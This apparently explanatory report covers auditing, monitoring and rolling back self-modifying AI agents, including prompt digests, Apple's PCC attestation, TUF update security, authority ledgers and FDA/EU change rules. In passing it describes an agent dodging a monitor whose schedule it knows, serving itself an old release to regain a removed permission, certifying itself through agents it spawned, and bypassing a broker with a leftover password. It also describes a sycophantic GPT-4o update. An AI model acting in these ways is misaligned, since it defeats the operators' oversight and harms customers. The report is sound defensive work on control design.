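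The dates in such a repository are also weak evidence, because whoever makes a commit can set its date. Willison had an AI agent turn Anthropic's page of published prompts into a Git repository with invented commit dates, to make the changes easier to browse. He was open about this and it did no harm, but an auditor who wants to know when a prompt was in use needs a timestamp from someone other than the committer, such as the operator of a transparency log.

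Published prompts may also leave things out. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not its API, and the Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding that they omit the descriptions of the model's tools. The files in xAI's repository are templates with blanks that software fills in at run time, so even an exact copy differs slightly from what the model receives. In the summer of 2026, xAI released the whole source code of Grok Build, including its prompts. Willison counted 844,530 lines, which xAI published in a single commit, so readers cannot see earlier versions.

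Asking an agent for its prompt doesn't reliably reveal it. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, it refused and agreed that its instructions told it to refuse. Willison later added that the refusal might have been a display fault. Another user obtained some text, but Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated that.

### One changed line in version 42

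Suppose the approved prompt for version 42 contains the line "If the order search fails, say so and offer to try again." A week after release, somebody edits the copy on the server to read "If the order search fails, say that we have no such order." A program that measures the live system would find the following:

| Component | Signed manifest | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and permission checks (code) | 7d20… | 7d20… |
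| Order-search tool (code) | 4fb8… | 4fb8… |
| System prompt (text) | 2a9d… | 63ce… |
| Model weights | e85a… | e85a… |
| Digest of the manifest itself | b41c… | f207… |

The comparison takes four steps.

1. A monitoring program, on a machine the agent cannot reach, checks the signature on manifest b41c… and confirms that the company has not withdrawn its approval.
2. The program computes the digest of each component as the server actually uses it. For the prompt, this means the text that goes to the model, because the file in the repository hasn't changed.
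3. It compares the two sets of digests and finds that the prompt differs.
4. It alerts a person, who compares the saved prompt with the live one and sees the changed line.

The company can't tell from the digests who made the edit. It needs the server's access records for that, and the agent must not be able to alter those either.

A monitor that runs at intervals can miss a short-lived edit. If it checks every T minutes and an edit lasts d minutes, where d is less than T, the chance that a check falls within the edit is

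d / T

With checks every ten minutes, an edit that lasts four minutes has a 40% chance of detection, and an agent that knew the schedule could avoid the checks. Storing the prompt's digest with every answer is therefore better, and it also lets the company identify which customers received answers under the altered prompt. In May 2025, Grok cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt edit of 14 May was responsible. A digest stored with each answer would have shown whether the altered prompt was in use.

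A prompt that contains the date or a customer's name has a different digest whenever that value changes. To avoid false alarms, the company can put the template's digest in the manifest and record the filled-in values separately.

The company could also make the server refuse any prompt whose digest isn't in a signed manifest. The edit would then fail without affecting customers. Urgent corrections would take longer because someone would have to sign them, but a prompt is short enough to review in minutes.

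### What the comparison misses

Remote tools can change an agent's behaviour while every digest stays the same. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one in July 2025, it searched the web and found a viral joke in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk, the company's owner, had said. Nobody had needed to edit a file to cause either fault. xAI, whose account Willison quotes, responded by changing the prompt, this time with a public commit. The mail-order company's agent depends in the same way on the couriers' tracking services. The company can save each service's description and watch for changes, but it can't approve the replies in advance.

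The agent's memory has no approved digest, because it is supposed to change, but the company can record each write to it.

The mail-order company cannot see an outside provider's server-side settings. For example, xAI's repository has included prefixes that xAI inserts ahead of the prompts of customers who use Grok through its API. If the mail-order company were one of those customers, the prefix would be part of its agent's instructions, but its own monitor would never record it. The provider could also change a filter or the weights, and the company could only look for signs of this in the model's answers.

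### One request to Private Cloud Compute

In PCC, the customer's own device checks the server before it sends anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presented the design in June 2024, and Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, later examined how iPhones and Macs carry it out. Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. The request goes through these steps:

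1. The phone identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token, which proves that it may use the service. Apple signs the token without seeing it, so nobody can later connect it to the phone's owner.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens. The exchange goes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. The phone can skip the first two steps if it still has tokens.
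3. The phone asks for servers, and Apple's load balancer offers a small group that are likely to be free.
4. The phone checks each server's measurement, which the server's hardware has signed, against a public log of approved software. It rejects any server whose software isn't in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the accepted servers can read it, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
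6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

Because of the fourth step, if an employee loaded altered software onto a server at 3:15 in the morning, phones would refuse to use that server. To reach users, the altered software would have to appear in the log, and Apple could not remove the entry without detection.

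Apple also left out remote logins and debugging tools, and the server's hardware prevents it from loading new code while it runs, so the code stays as it was when the hardware measured it. A self-modifying agent could still operate under such a rule if it wrote its edits to a separate copy and that copy became a new release with its own log entry. The order database could take the phone's role and reject requests from any agent whose measurement wasn't in the log.

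### What outside researchers can check

Apple releases the binaries of every production version, along with tools for studying them. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can use the tools to check the log's consistency, download a release and run it in a virtual machine with demonstration models. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

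However, researchers may have to wait for a release, which Apple promises to publish within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out. Phones can use a release as soon as it is logged, so for up to three months they may be relying on software that no outsider has examined. This may be tolerable for Apple, but an agent that committed changes as often as Hope, the Ouroboros agent, would go through about 600 versions in that time.

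The binaries are also hard to connect to readable source code. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) describes attestation as the final link in a chain, which lets users confirm that a particular machine is running a trusted binary. PCC lacks the earlier link, from source to binary, because Apple publishes only part of the source and the builds are not reproducible. Researchers have to reverse-engineer the binaries to learn what they do.

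Dittmar and colleagues found a case where the servers did not behave as the published source suggested. When they replaced the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, the servers still processed the request. The published source contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the check seems to be switched off. They could also use the same "one-time" token for two to five requests. Neither fault gave access to anyone without a valid one-time token, so the immediate risk was small. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

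The log may still have been correct, since the servers could have been running exactly the logged software with one option turned off. That possibility is a reason for a release record to cover settings as well as code.

A flaw that Apple has since fixed exposed a more serious gap of the same kind. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that an attacker could have placed a configuration file on a server as it started up and diverted operational data, such as the length of each request. The attestation covered the installed software but not the writable files that can influence it, so the altered server would have looked identical to a clean one. The researcher who found it demonstrated the flaw only in Apple's test environment and received $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's official entry, lists the release that fixed it,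 so anyone can tell which logged versions were vulnerable.

PCC is also gaining the parts that are hardest to measure. In 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a new contents list for Apple's security guide. The list includes settings that Apple can change at run time, a gateway for tools, and an agent that keeps limited state between requests.

### Who holds the keys, and what it costs

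*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The criticism is fair, since Apple also approves the server software and writes the phone software that checks it. The design protects well against intruders and individual employees, but if Apple itself turned dishonest, the log would mainly help outsiders prove it later.

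In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use processors from Intel and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises a tamper-evident ledger of all the hardware there. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation will rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so a single stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple alone still decides which software its devices trust. It planned to introduce the full protections gradually over the summer, so an auditor would need to know which ones applied on a given day. The accountants Ernst & Young have also examined Apple's controls over preparing PCC servers for use (Apple, 2026), but the audit period ended on 30 April, before PCC was extended to Google's data centres.

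All this takes a lot of work. Apple designed its own servers and operating system, and it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case. An outside observer monitors further checks when the servers arrive. Engineers have to fix outages without logging in, using only logs and measurements Apple has approved in advance. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, also discusses delays and the cost of computing power as drawbacks of such designs.

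The mail-order company doesn't need most of Apple's system. Apple wants to convince strangers that even its own staff cannot read their data, while the mail-order company mainly wants to know that the agent it is running is the one it approved. A monitor on a separate machine and a server that rejects unsigned prompts would provide most of that assurance at far lower cost.

### Red Hat's signed agent cards

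A less demanding approach than Apple's is to check an agent's "agent card" when the agent is deployed. This is a file that some agents share with other agents to describe their identity and abilities. In August 2026, the software company Red Hat described an experimental way to check these cards in Rossoctl, which manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

Rossoctl could already verify the identity of a running agent. But Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains that an attacker could replace the agent's card in storage, for instance with one that redirected traffic, and the identity check would still pass. Red Hat therefore combined two checks:

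| Check | When the evidence is created | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore signature with SLSA provenance | When the build workflow produces the card | The card came from a known repository and workflow |
| Identity of the running program | While the agent runs | The card belongs to the program that presents it |

Before accepting a signed card, Rossoctl verifies the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, and looks for the entry in Sigstore's public log. It also extracts the commit the card came from, so an auditor can trace a running agent back to its source. Rossoctl first puts the card's fields into a standard order, because files with the same content in different orders would otherwise have different digests. The mail-order company could use the same method for its settings files.

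Operators can start in an audit mode that reports failures without blocking anything, which is sensible because many existing cards have no signature. Once they turn audit mode off, Rossoctl blocks any card whose signature fails but still accepts cards with no signature. An attacker who altered a card could also delete its signature, and Rossoctl would treat the card as one whose owner had not started signing yet. Rossoctl displays which cards lack provenance, so an operator could set an alert for any card that loses its signature.

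Red Hat acknowledges that a valid card doesn't prove the agent has the skills it lists. The card also might not reveal the changed line in version 42, because it describes the agent to other agents and need not contain its system prompt. Both checks could therefore pass while the agent was telling customers that their orders did not exist.

SPIRE, a related project that issues identities to running agents, may help with this. It has an experimental feature that refuses an identity to any program whose container image, the package it runs from, is unsigned. If the company built the prompt into the image, changing even one line would require a new image and a new signature, but if the server loaded the prompt from a separate settings file, the line could be changed without either.

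## Rolling back a self-modified agent

If somebody alters a prompt on the server, the mail-order company can restore the approved text. A fault in the approved release itself is harder to undo because, by the time anyone notices it, the agent has usually written to its memory and acted on customers' orders. Two incidents, at OpenAI and Anthropic, show how faulty releases get past testing. People made the changes in both cases, but an agent's edits to itself can fail in the same ways.

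### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals determine which answers a model learns to give more often, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

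The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the evaluation and user trial results. It later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
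| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The prompt change was a sensible first step because it was quick, but it created a third configuration, with the new weights and a corrected prompt. During the 24-hour rollback, some users presumably had this configuration while others already had the old weights. Anyone investigating a harmful answer from that Monday would need to know which configuration produced it. There was little public information about the update, since OpenAI had not announced it in advance and admits that its release notes contained too little information.

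### Three regressions in Claude Code

In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the harness. None of them altered a model's weights, and customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
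| Old reasoning deleted from sessions after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| System prompt told the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The second change contained a bug. The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. As a result, Claude Code lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices while it was still working on a task, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

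That bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. The third change looked safe after weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run after the complaints showed a 3% drop in performance.

The overlapping dates would have complicated a rollback. If an engineer had noticed the forgetfulness on 1 April and restored the 25 March release, the forgetfulness would have stopped but the lower reasoning effort would have remained. At that point, only releases from before 4 March were free of both faults. The previous version may therefore be a bad rollback target, so the release record should state the evidence for the chosen target.

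Reviewing the target again before restoring it is also worthwhile. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code change and the related repositories to two of its models, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A newer model might likewise find a fault in version 41 that nobody saw when the company approved it.

### How MOSS replaces an agent

Few self-modifying systems describe their rollback procedure in as much detail as MOSS, from May 2026. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, apply it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through Slack, Discord and other chat services. MOSS can rewrite OpenClaw's harness code as well as its prompts and skills. An update goes through seven steps:

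1. A scheduled scan reads recent conversations and collects passages in which the agent did badly. Users can also flag a bad answer.
2. A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, diagnoses the failures, plans a repair and writes it as a single commit. Further runs of a coding agent review the plan and the code.
3. MOSS builds a candidate image, which is a complete, runnable package of the modified agent.
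4. It starts temporary copies of this image, without the user's data, and has them attempt the recorded tasks several times.
5. A model scores the results on four to seven points per task. MOSS fixes these points before the first edit, so the standard cannot change to suit the repair. If the repair succeeds, MOSS notifies the user and waits.
6. If the user consents, a supervising program outside the agent's container stops the live agent and starts it again from the candidate image.
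7. The supervisor then runs a health probe every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three successful probes in a row confirm the swap. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last image known to work.

The supervisor has to run outside the container because an agent that fails to start cannot restore itself. It looks up the last good image in a separate record instead of taking the image's name from the update request, so an outdated request can't cause a loop of rollbacks.

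The user normally consents to an update in conversation, and the agent then runs the command that applies it. An agent that misread a message could apparently apply an update the user had not approved. A confirmation button outside the conversation would be safer.

The health probe is also narrow. It checks that the container is running, that the agent has sent a recent heartbeat and that two status commands succeed. Three probes can take as little as ten seconds. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have passed these checks, as would Claude Code with any of its three faults. If an operator treats every image that passes as the new "last good" one, a fault that users notice a day later will already be in the rollback target.

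### What the MOSS experiment measured

Cai and colleagues tested one update on four office tasks from a benchmark called Claw-Eval. Two tasks involved checking whether a company had met its service deadlines, and two involved tracing why stock had not been reordered. Each came in Chinese and English. The scores are averages of three attempts, and the pass mark is 0.75:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
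| Service deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Service deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Reordering, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Reordering, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The agent had been combining several searches in one command and mixing up the results. The repair made it run searches one at a time. It added 177 lines of code in three files and kept the same model, DeepSeek V3.2.

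This is an improvement on the recorded failures, but only one task reached the pass mark on average, and that task accounts for nearly half of the total gain. The experiment tested the repairs on the same four tasks the agent had failed, so the scores can't show whether it became worse at anything else. It also automated consent. Cai and colleagues do not report a test of the rollback itself, in which a new image fails its health probe and the supervisor restores the old one.

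### Why restoring the image does not restore the agent

MOSS stores conversations, memory, credentials and the agent's settings outside the image, so neither a swap nor a rollback changes them. This is deliberate, since users want their agent to improve without losing its memory of them. But anything the faulty version wrote there will also remain after the rollback.

Suppose version 42 of the mail-order company's agent reports "no orders found" whenever the database fails. During a failure on Tuesday, it records in its notes that thirty customers have never ordered anything. On Friday the company restores version 41. Every file matches the old manifest, 30f7…, but the agent now reads those notes and may repeat the mistake to the same customers.

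The company could restore an old copy of the state as well, but this causes other problems:

| State | If the company keeps it | If the company restores last week's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Version 42's false notes remain | The agent forgets a week of genuine conversations |
| Outgoing messages | Version 41 may be unable to read a format that version 42 introduced | The agent may send the same messages again |
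| Credentials | Version 42 may have copied them somewhere unsafe | Passwords changed during the week no longer work |
| Record of refunds | The total is correct | The agent may pay the same refund twice |

Zhu and Wang cite earlier research on two of these dangers. An agent restored from a saved copy may repeat an action or regain a permission it had lost.

Treating each kind of state separately works better. If the company labels every memory entry with the version that wrote it, it can keep the other entries and set aside version 42's for a person to check. It should never roll back the record of refunds, because the money has already left its account.

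*Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps versions of an agent's prompts, tools, memory rules and other parts, and can restore an earlier one. The paper is unusually explicit about what a rollback cannot do. After a complete restoration, the active configuration, the version record, and the version that other parts of the system will use must all match. If the company restored the old search tool but a running task still held the new one in its working memory, the record would show version 41 while some customers received answers from version 42's tool.

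The protocol can restore only what it has saved, and a version number does not guarantee that anyone kept the files. Restoring an old rule for what the agent remembers does not remove the memories it stored under the new rule. *Autogenesis* acknowledges that restoration also cannot undo actions the agent has already taken in the outside world, such as emailing a customer. The published examples cover successful updates but not recovery from a faulty one.

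Neither MOSS nor Autogenesis comes with a tested recovery procedure, so the mail-order company should rehearse its own. It could give version 42 a copy of last week's state, have it process saved requests with all outgoing messages blocked, and then switch back to version 41. This rehearsal would reveal an unreadable message format before it affected any customer.

### When an attacker performs the rollback

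A company that can easily restore an old version also has to stop other people from doing so. Suppose version 40 had a flaw that let customers read each other's orders, and the company fixed it in version 41. The signature on version 40 is still valid, so an attacker who controls the download server could offer that version to the company's machines, and a program that checks only the signature would install it.

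The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for secure software updates, begun in 2009. Its *Security* defines a rollback attack as giving an updater files older than those it has already seen. To prevent this, TUF requires the updater to remember what it has seen and reject anything older.

The agent itself might attempt such an attack. If a later release removed one of its permissions, an agent with access to the download server could regain the permission by serving an earlier release to its own machine. The signature would be genuine, and a review of the agent's edits would not reveal the attack because the agent had edited no code.

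TUF prevents this with numbered, signed lists. The The Update Framework specification sets out the following checks for an ordinary update:

1. The updater downloads the timestamp file, a short statement that identifies the current snapshot file. The updater checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
2. It downloads the snapshot file, which gives the current number of every list of software. It stops if any of these numbers has fallen or any list has disappeared.
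3. It downloads the list of software, which gives the size and digest of each package.
4. It downloads the package and compares the digest.

A separate file, the root, names the keys that may sign each of the others.

The numbers belong to the lists and not to the packages. This lets the company restore an old package deliberately by publishing a new list with a higher number. TUF has no special procedure for a deliberate rollback, but its normal procedure for changing a package is enough. In this invented sequence, the company releases the old files as version 43:

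| List offered to the updater | Package on the list | Updater's response |
|---|---|---|
| 107, from the company | Version 41, manifest 30f7… | Installs it |
| 108, from the company | Version 42, manifest b41c… | Installs it |
| 107, repeated by an attacker | Version 41, manifest 30f7… | Rejects it, because 107 is less than 108 |
| 109, from the company | Version 43, manifest 30f7… | Installs it |

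The third and fourth rows offer the same files, but only someone with the company's signing keys can produce list 109. TUF recommends keeping most of these keys offline, so the company should decide in advance who will fetch them for an emergency rollback.

An attacker could also hide list 109 and keep offering list 108, leaving the company's servers on the faulty version. TUF calls this a freeze attack and counters it with expiry dates. An updater that finds only expired lists will report a problem, so the expiry date on the timestamp file limits how long an attacker can secretly delay a rollback. A one-day limit would be reasonable for an agent that handles refunds.

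An attacker who briefly obtained the signing keys could also abuse the counter by publishing list 1,000,000, which would make every genuine list after it look old. To recover, the company has to replace the stolen keys, and its updaters then delete the inflated numbers they stored.

All of this depends on the updater keeping a record of what it has already accepted. *CVE-2022-29173* (2022), a vulnerability notice, describes a version of TUF's software in the Go programming language that ignored lists it had previously accepted. Its rollback checks therefore failed, so an attacker could make it install older software with known flaws. The mail-order company could cause a similar failure by restoring a server's whole disk from a backup, which would also restore an old counter. It should store the counter on another machine, where neither a restoration nor the agent can change it.

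MOSS's automatic return to the last good image seems to break TUF's rule against older files. The company can reconcile the two by raising the stored version number only after the new version passes its health probe. Until then, the supervisor may go back one step without a new signature, but any later return to old files needs a new signed list.

### Why a restored version is a new generation

TUF controls which files a machine installs, but not what the agent may do once it is running. A rollback can cause problems with the agent's permissions too. If the company's payment system recognises version 41 by its digest, restoring that version's files could also restore its old permissions and spending limit.

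Zhu and Wang solve this by separating an agent's files from its authority. They call each period in which a version holds authority a generation. Its identity is a digest of several items, which in simplified form are

id = H(r, p, A, n, m)

Here H computes a digest, r identifies the original grant of authority, p is the previous generation, A identifies the whole line of ancestors, n is a new serial number and m is the digest of the manifest. Versions 41 and 43 have the same r and m but different p, A and n, so the payment system treats them as different agents and does not accept version 41's old permits from version 43.

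Two components outside the agent enforce this. A ledger records which generation is active and what it has spent. A broker stands between the agent and anything it could damage, such as the payment system, and checks the ledger before allowing each action.

Money that one generation has spent stays spent for its successors. If B is the original budget, c the total spent so far and bᵢ the amount left to active generation i, the ledger enforces

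c + Σ bᵢ ≤ B

Suppose the company allows its agent $100 in refunds. Version 41 spends $35, version 42 spends another $25, and the company then rolls back:

| Event | Total spent | Left for the active generation |
|---|---|---|
| Version 41 starts | $0 | $100 |
| Version 42 replaces it | $35 | $65 |
| Version 43 starts, with version 41's files | $60 | $40 |

If restoring the old files had also restored the old allowance, version 43 would have had the $65 that version 41 left unspent, and total refunds could have reached $35 + $25 + $65 = $125.

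The ledger retires the old generation and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash during the switch can't leave both able to spend or leave the company without a working agent.

The new generation also needs new approval, whereas Ouroboros exempts restores from review. The reviewer could presumably rely on the old test results, so approval need not take long.

### Forks divide authority

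A self-modifying agent may produce two promising successors and keep both. If the company checked each one separately against a $40 limit, both would pass, and together they could spend $80. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the successors must share what remains of the limit, so one might get $25 and the other $15.

The same problem arises with permissions. Suppose one child may read customers' addresses and the other may send messages to outside companies. Neither can leak the addresses alone, but together they could. The protocol therefore doesn't let cooperating agents combine their permissions, and each complete action must fall within the permissions granted to a single generation.

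A fork also retires the parent. A company moving its customers gradually from version 41 to version 42 would have to create two new generations, one with each version's files, and split the budget between them. The prototype is stricter and gives each type of action to only one child, so only one of the two could issue refunds, which would make a gradual move awkward.

### Revoking a version and its descendants

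If the company discovers that version 42 was malicious, it may want to revoke the authority of everything derived from it. Each generation carries identifiers for all its ancestors, and the broker refuses any action by a generation with a revoked ancestor. The company doesn't have to find every copy, because the broker will refuse even a descendant that has been offline for a month when it next tries to act.

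If version 43 rolls an agent back to version 41's files but receives its authority from version 42, revoking version 42 also disables version 43. A release record needs to name both the version that supplied the files and the version that supplied the authority.

To run the old files after revoking version 42, the company needs a new grant from somebody outside the agent's control, and no other generation in the group may be active at the time. The new grant does not inherit the old spending total, although a permanent ceiling limits the grant's size. If the company still wants total refunds to stay within $100, whoever issues the grant has to subtract the earlier refunds and set it at $40, because the protocol does not deduct them automatically.

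### No agent may certify itself

An independent certifier has to approve a new generation before it can act. Zhu and Wang define independence by who controls the certifier. If version 41 started three other agents under different names and had them approve version 42, the ledger would treat their approvals as version 41's own. The definition would also exclude a human's account if the agent had its password, provided that the ledger's register of who controls what was accurate.

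That register is the weak point, because somebody has to decide in advance which accounts belong to whom, and the protocol cannot detect an undeclared connection. It also cannot check whether a certifier did the work carefully. Two companies could run separate reviewers on the same model, and the reviewers would count as independent even though they would tend to miss the same problems. The mail-order company should therefore look for certifiers with different controllers and different methods, such as a person who reads the edits and a test team that runs the agent.

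### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

The researchers wrote 32 test cases, of which the ledger should allow 14 and refuse 18. They ran each case through two differently built interfaces, and all 64 replays gave the expected result. They also compared the protocol with simplified versions of other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Trust an agent as long as its session stays open | 14 |
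| Refuse any agent whose files have changed | 18 |
| Revoke permissions along the chain of delegation | 23 |
| Check each new version separately against its parent's limits | 29 |
| Full protocol | 32 |

The fourth rule failed on only three cases, but those cases concerned copied budgets and inherited authority, which are problems that arise when agents fork or return to old versions. The full protocol may therefore add more than the small number of errors suggests. The scores also depend on which cases Zhu and Wang included, so they don't show how often each rule would fail in practice.

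In another test, the researchers altered 28 records of past decisions and recomputed the surrounding digests so that a simple digest check would find nothing wrong. A separate checking program rejected all 28. This is encouraging, but even if the 28 were a random sample of all possible alterations, a checker that missed 10% of them would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 28. The researchers also interrupted a handover at 16 points, and each time the ledger recovered to a state with exactly one active generation.

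The prototype also gave the expected results with an OurArk descendant and with an agent altered by the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool. For the second test, the researchers supplied the edit themselves instead of running the system's full evolution.

The prototype is not yet ready for the mail-order company to install. It has no public-key signatures, so it can check which certifier an approval names but not whether that certifier sent it. An agent that could write to the ledger's input could approve itself under somebody else's name. None of the eight fixed fields in the prototype's manifest is specifically for the system prompt, so an operator would have to add one to detect the changed sentence in version 42.

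The guarantees also cover only actions that pass through the broker. If an old settings file still contains the password to the payment system, the agent can issue refunds directly, and the ledger will still show $40 left.

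## Medical-device and EU rules for systems that change after approval

Zhu and Wang's protocol requires approval of each new version before it may act. Medical-device law has long had a similar rule for important changes, which slows down software that could improve every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets manufacturers obtain approval for some changes before making them. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, although for many systems no regulator examines the planned changes first.

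### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to send the FDA a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device, changes consistent with that plan need no new submission.

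The statute is binding, but the FDA's guidance on writing a plan for AI is only advice. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025). The agency issued it on 18 August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 edition, which describes them as follows:

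1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often to expect updates. It also states whether software or people will put the changes into effect, and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for updating devices and informing users. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change.
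3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

A change needs no new submission if the plan describes it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. Changes too minor to have needed a submission are outside the plan, but the manufacturer must still document them.

The 2024 edition describes an imaginary hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker has a plan to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. If false alarms fall and the monitor still detects instability within the agreed margin, the maker can release the new model. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

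Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If each version were allowed to be two percentage points worse than the one before, ten successive versions could lose 20 points and still pass every comparison with the previous version, but a comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

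*Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026) makes some of these recommendations law for software that takes measurements from medical images and has a change plan. Manufacturers must document the planned changes and how they will test them, assess the risks, and include a version history in the labelling. The rule took effect on 17 June 2026.

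### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, from the company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a team that includes Imvaria staff, describe how the company made this single planned change. They ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

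| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly cleared, of 217 without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but the protocol only required version 2 to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, after allowing for chance. That margin is generous, and a version that detected only 30 patients might have passed. Such a version would probably have failed another test, which required convincing evidence of a detection rate above 30%. A fixed minimum is therefore a useful addition to a comparison with the previous version.

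The software still uses version 1 when a patient has no recorded lung capacity, as was the case for 29 of the 300 patients. The record of each diagnosis should therefore show which model produced it.

The plan that covered the change is harder to identify. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues trace it to the device's original authorisation, which they date to 2024. But FDA (2025) lists an authorised plan under a separate clearance of 7 November 2025, and the clearance letter confirms that the agency reviewed a plan then. Imvaria may have replaced an earlier plan. FDA guidance gives every plan a title and a version number, and a release record should include both.

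### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

Most of the duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider (the company or person responsible for it) must assess whether it conforms to the Act. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

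Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

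It is debatable whether an agent that rewrites its tools "continues to learn", since its weights may never change. The question may matter little in practice because the general definition already excludes planned changes.

Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

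The provider must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. Annex IV requires the documentation to identify the version and its relation to previous versions, describe any planned changes and the relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and include the test reports. The provider must also update it as needed to keep it current.

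The legal minimum for keeping logs is six months, and an agent that changes weekly goes through about 26 versions in that time. Someone who challenges a decision a year later might find a description of the version responsible but no log of what it did. The operator of such an agent should keep logs for longer where privacy law allows.

### The dates as they stand in December 2026

These duties for high-risk systems are law but do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, until the EU postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that oversee assessments. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

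| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring or education | 2 December 2027 |
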